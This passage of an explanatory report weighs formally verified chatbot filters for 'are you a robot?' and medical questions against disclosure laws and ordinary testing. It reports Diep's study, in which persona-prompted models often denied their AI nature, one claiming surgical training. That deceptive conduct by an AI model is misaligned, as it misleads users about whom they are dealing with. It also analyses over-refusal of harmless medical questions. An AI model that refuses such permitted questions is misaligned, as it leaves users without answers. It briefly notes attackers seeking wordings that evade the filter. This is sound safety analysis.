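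If the fixed reply to medical questions is a refusal, every false alarm leaves a non-medical question unanswered. The adversarially trained network flagged about 7% of the non-medical test questions. These were random Reddit questions, so the rate may be closer to what it would be for a general chatbot, but 7% of ordinary questions is still a lot to refuse.

### Whether current chatbots admit to being machines

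The filter matters less if the chatbot behind it answers honestly. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested whether sixteen models would disclose that they are AI. The models had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights. Diep gave each model one of six system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. Four prompts assigned a human profession, one described an AI assistant, and one was empty. The models answered four questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Another language model judged whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged being an AI.

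| System prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI (%) |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9 |
| None | 99.8 |
| Financial advisor | 60.1 |
| Small business owner | 34.3 |
| Classical musician | 26.5 |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0 |

When asked the first question, models playing neurosurgeons acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of answers. One model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations as its own experience. Averaged across the four professions, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% depending on the model, and a model's size predicted very little of this difference.

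In a second experiment, Diep added one sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." This raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered disclosure to 12.4%. The effect of the added sentence varied by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

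Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so these figures don't show how often the models would deny being one when asked directly. A model that recounts a surgical residency when asked about its training might still admit to being a machine if asked bluntly. The sample also contains no closed models and nothing released in 2026.

A filter could still help more users get a truthful answer. Suppose 10,000 users ask whether they are talking to a robot and the filter misses 1.4% of their questions. If the chatbot answers 99% of such questions truthfully, the filter reduces the number of users who get no truthful answer from 100 to about 1. If a persona lowers the chatbot's rate of truthful answers to 25%, the filter reduces that number from 7,500 to about 100. These figures assume that the filter and the chatbot fail independently, which is optimistic because awkward wording may confuse both. The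 benefit comes from the filter's recall, so it would be the same without certification.

The filter would probably not prevent the behaviour that Diep measured. The question "How did you acquire your knowledge?" resembles "do you have feelings?", which Gros and colleagues label as negative. A filter trained on their labels should let the question through, and the persona would then describe attending medical school.

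### What disclosure laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which inspired the work by Casadio and colleagues, makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, so a notice at the top of the chat is enough. An honest developer whose classifier misses a question has not shown the required intent. Casadio and colleagues wrote in 2022 that new laws oblige bots to identify themselves if asked, and later that compliance would in theory require perfect recognition of such questions, but this law contains no such duty and doesn't mention users' questions.

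The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure even if the user doesn't ask. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, obliges providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must learn this from the start of the first interaction, and the exception is narrow. A filter that discloses only on request is therefore too late to meet this duty. Fines for breaching it can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

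The filter could still help a provider stay consistent after the opening notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call for people to be "effectively and consistently informed". A chatbot that opened with a notice and later claimed to be human would seem inconsistent with that. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

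Utah's law comes closest to the classifier's task. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer asks in a "clear and unambiguous request". The section doesn't mention intent, and a business cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI made the false statement. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500. If 10,000 customers asked clearly, a filter with a recall of 98.6% would miss about 140 of them. If the language model then failed to disclose in all of those cases, the fines could reach about $350,000.

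Utah takes no enforcement action against a business if its AI clearly discloses that it is an AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. A permanent label on the chat window would presumably qualify, and it doesn't require a classifier to detect users' questions.

The certified class also doesn't exactly match Utah's wording, which requires a clear and unambiguous request. The merged class includes "You sound robotic", which is hardly such a request. Even "are you a nice person?", which Gros and colleagues label positive, may not count as one. The verified share for the merged class therefore doesn't measure what share of the questions that trigger the Utah duty have a proof.

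California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required what Casadio and colleagues had in mind, but a committee held it back on 29 August 2025. The bill would have obliged anyone using a bot to ensure that it discloses its identity at first contact, answers every question about its identity truthfully and doesn't try to mislead people about it. The penalty would have been $1,000 per violation. An opening notice alone would not have been enough, and a developer would have had good reason to worry about each missed question.

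### Whether a chatbot should refuse medical questions

For the medical filter, Casadio and colleagues consider it crucial that a chatbot "never gives medical advice". That was a reasonable precaution for the chatbots of 2022, but it is no longer safe to assume that developers or regulators want this. Utah now allows pilots in which AI systems prescribe medication. Its disclosure law also recognizes that medical advice from generative AI can be lawful. The law classes such advice as a high-risk interaction and requires licensed professionals who provide it through AI to disclose this prominently and meet all the requirements of their profession.

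The premise was already open to doubt in 2022. Abercrombie and Rieser designed their risk levels so that each developer could choose a limit. A general assistant might give only low-risk information, while a specialist medical chatbot could also recommend next steps. They found the systems they tested were fairly good at avoiding the highest risk levels but poor at giving useful general medical information. Alexa gave no medical information in 69% of its replies.

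None of the published measures penalizes a filter for refusing a medical question that the chatbot could have answered safely. Blocking the question about hot dogs and cocaine counts as a success in both precision and recall. About 87% of the medical questions in Abercrombie and Rieser's test sets were non-serious, so most of the filter's successes on this dataset would be refusals of questions like that one. Even with 95% precision, a filter could be wrong in most of its refusals from the user's point of view.

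The proof guarantees only that the classifier outputs "medical", so the developer can choose a response other than refusal. The system could send the message to a specialised medical model, show a page that doctors have checked, or add a warning to the ordinary answer. A warning may be useful, since Diep cites a 2025 analysis by Sharma and colleagues that found medical disclaimers becoming less common from one generation of models to the next.

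Any of these would use the classifier only for routing, so the quality of the answer would depend on whatever comes after it. A filter on incoming messages can't detect a dangerous answer. Casadio and colleagues suggest that their method might also apply to filters on a chatbot's output, which would address this more directly, but they haven't tested it. Certifying an output filter would first require defining regions of dangerous answers, which could be difficult because one wrong dose can make a long answer harmful.

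### The case for a partial guarantee

Test results apply to messages that resemble the test set. Recall may drop if users begin to phrase their questions differently, or if someone deliberately looks for wordings that get past the filter. It can't drop inside the proved regions, so if at least a share c of users' questions falls inside them, the filter will catch at least that share, however badly it does elsewhere.

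The proofs are also easy to repeat. An auditor who doesn't trust a developer's test results can run a different verifier on the same network and regions. When the developer retrains the network, the verifier can recheck the regions within hours and show which guarantees no longer hold. A test set can also reveal regressions, but only on the exact sentences it contains.

The method takes little compute because the classifier is tiny and the encoder is unchanged. A company that already runs such a classifier could verify it without changing the product. Partly because they were seeking proofs, Casadio and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, which reduced the number of missed questions.

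### The case that ordinary testing is enough

Most of these benefits don't depend on the proofs. Adversarial training improves recall whether or not anyone runs a verifier afterwards. The guaranteed minimum is also less useful than it looks, because a developer can learn c only by collecting real questions and counting how many fall inside proved regions. The developer could instead run the classifier on the same questions and measure recall directly. Recall on that sample is always at least c, since the classifier catches every question inside the proved regions and usually many outside them.

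In the published results for the small encoder with filtered regions, the proved regions contained 21.65% of altered robot questions and 70.6% of altered medical ones, while the classifier caught about 94% of altered robot questions and 95% of altered medical ones in the test set. The two measurements use different sentences, but the gap on robot questions is too wide for that to explain much of it. Someone searching for wording that gets past the filter would have no reason to stay inside the proved regions, so the guaranteed minimum offers little protection against them.

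The proofs don't change what the filter does, either. In the version that Casadio and colleagues recommend, the filter flags a message if it lies in a proved region or if the classifier flags it. But the classifier has been proved to flag everything in those regions, so checking them never catches an additional message.

A developer can ensure that every message in a region gets the fixed reply without using a verifier, by adding a rule that flags any message whose embedding falls inside one of the boxes. The rule also works for the boxes that Marabou could not prove. It would cause some extra false alarms, since the unproved boxes may contain unrelated sentences that the classifier now lets through. The developer could measure these false alarms on ordinary messages and drop the boxes that cause the most.

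For identity questions, a program can give an even simpler guarantee, without embeddings, by checking whether the grammar of Gros and colleagues can produce the message. Every sentence this check labelled positive was positive, but it missed more than half of the new workers' positive sentences, so it would need a trained classifier behind it. However, a developer can read the grammar's rules, add a missing phrasing and know exactly which sentences the check will now catch.
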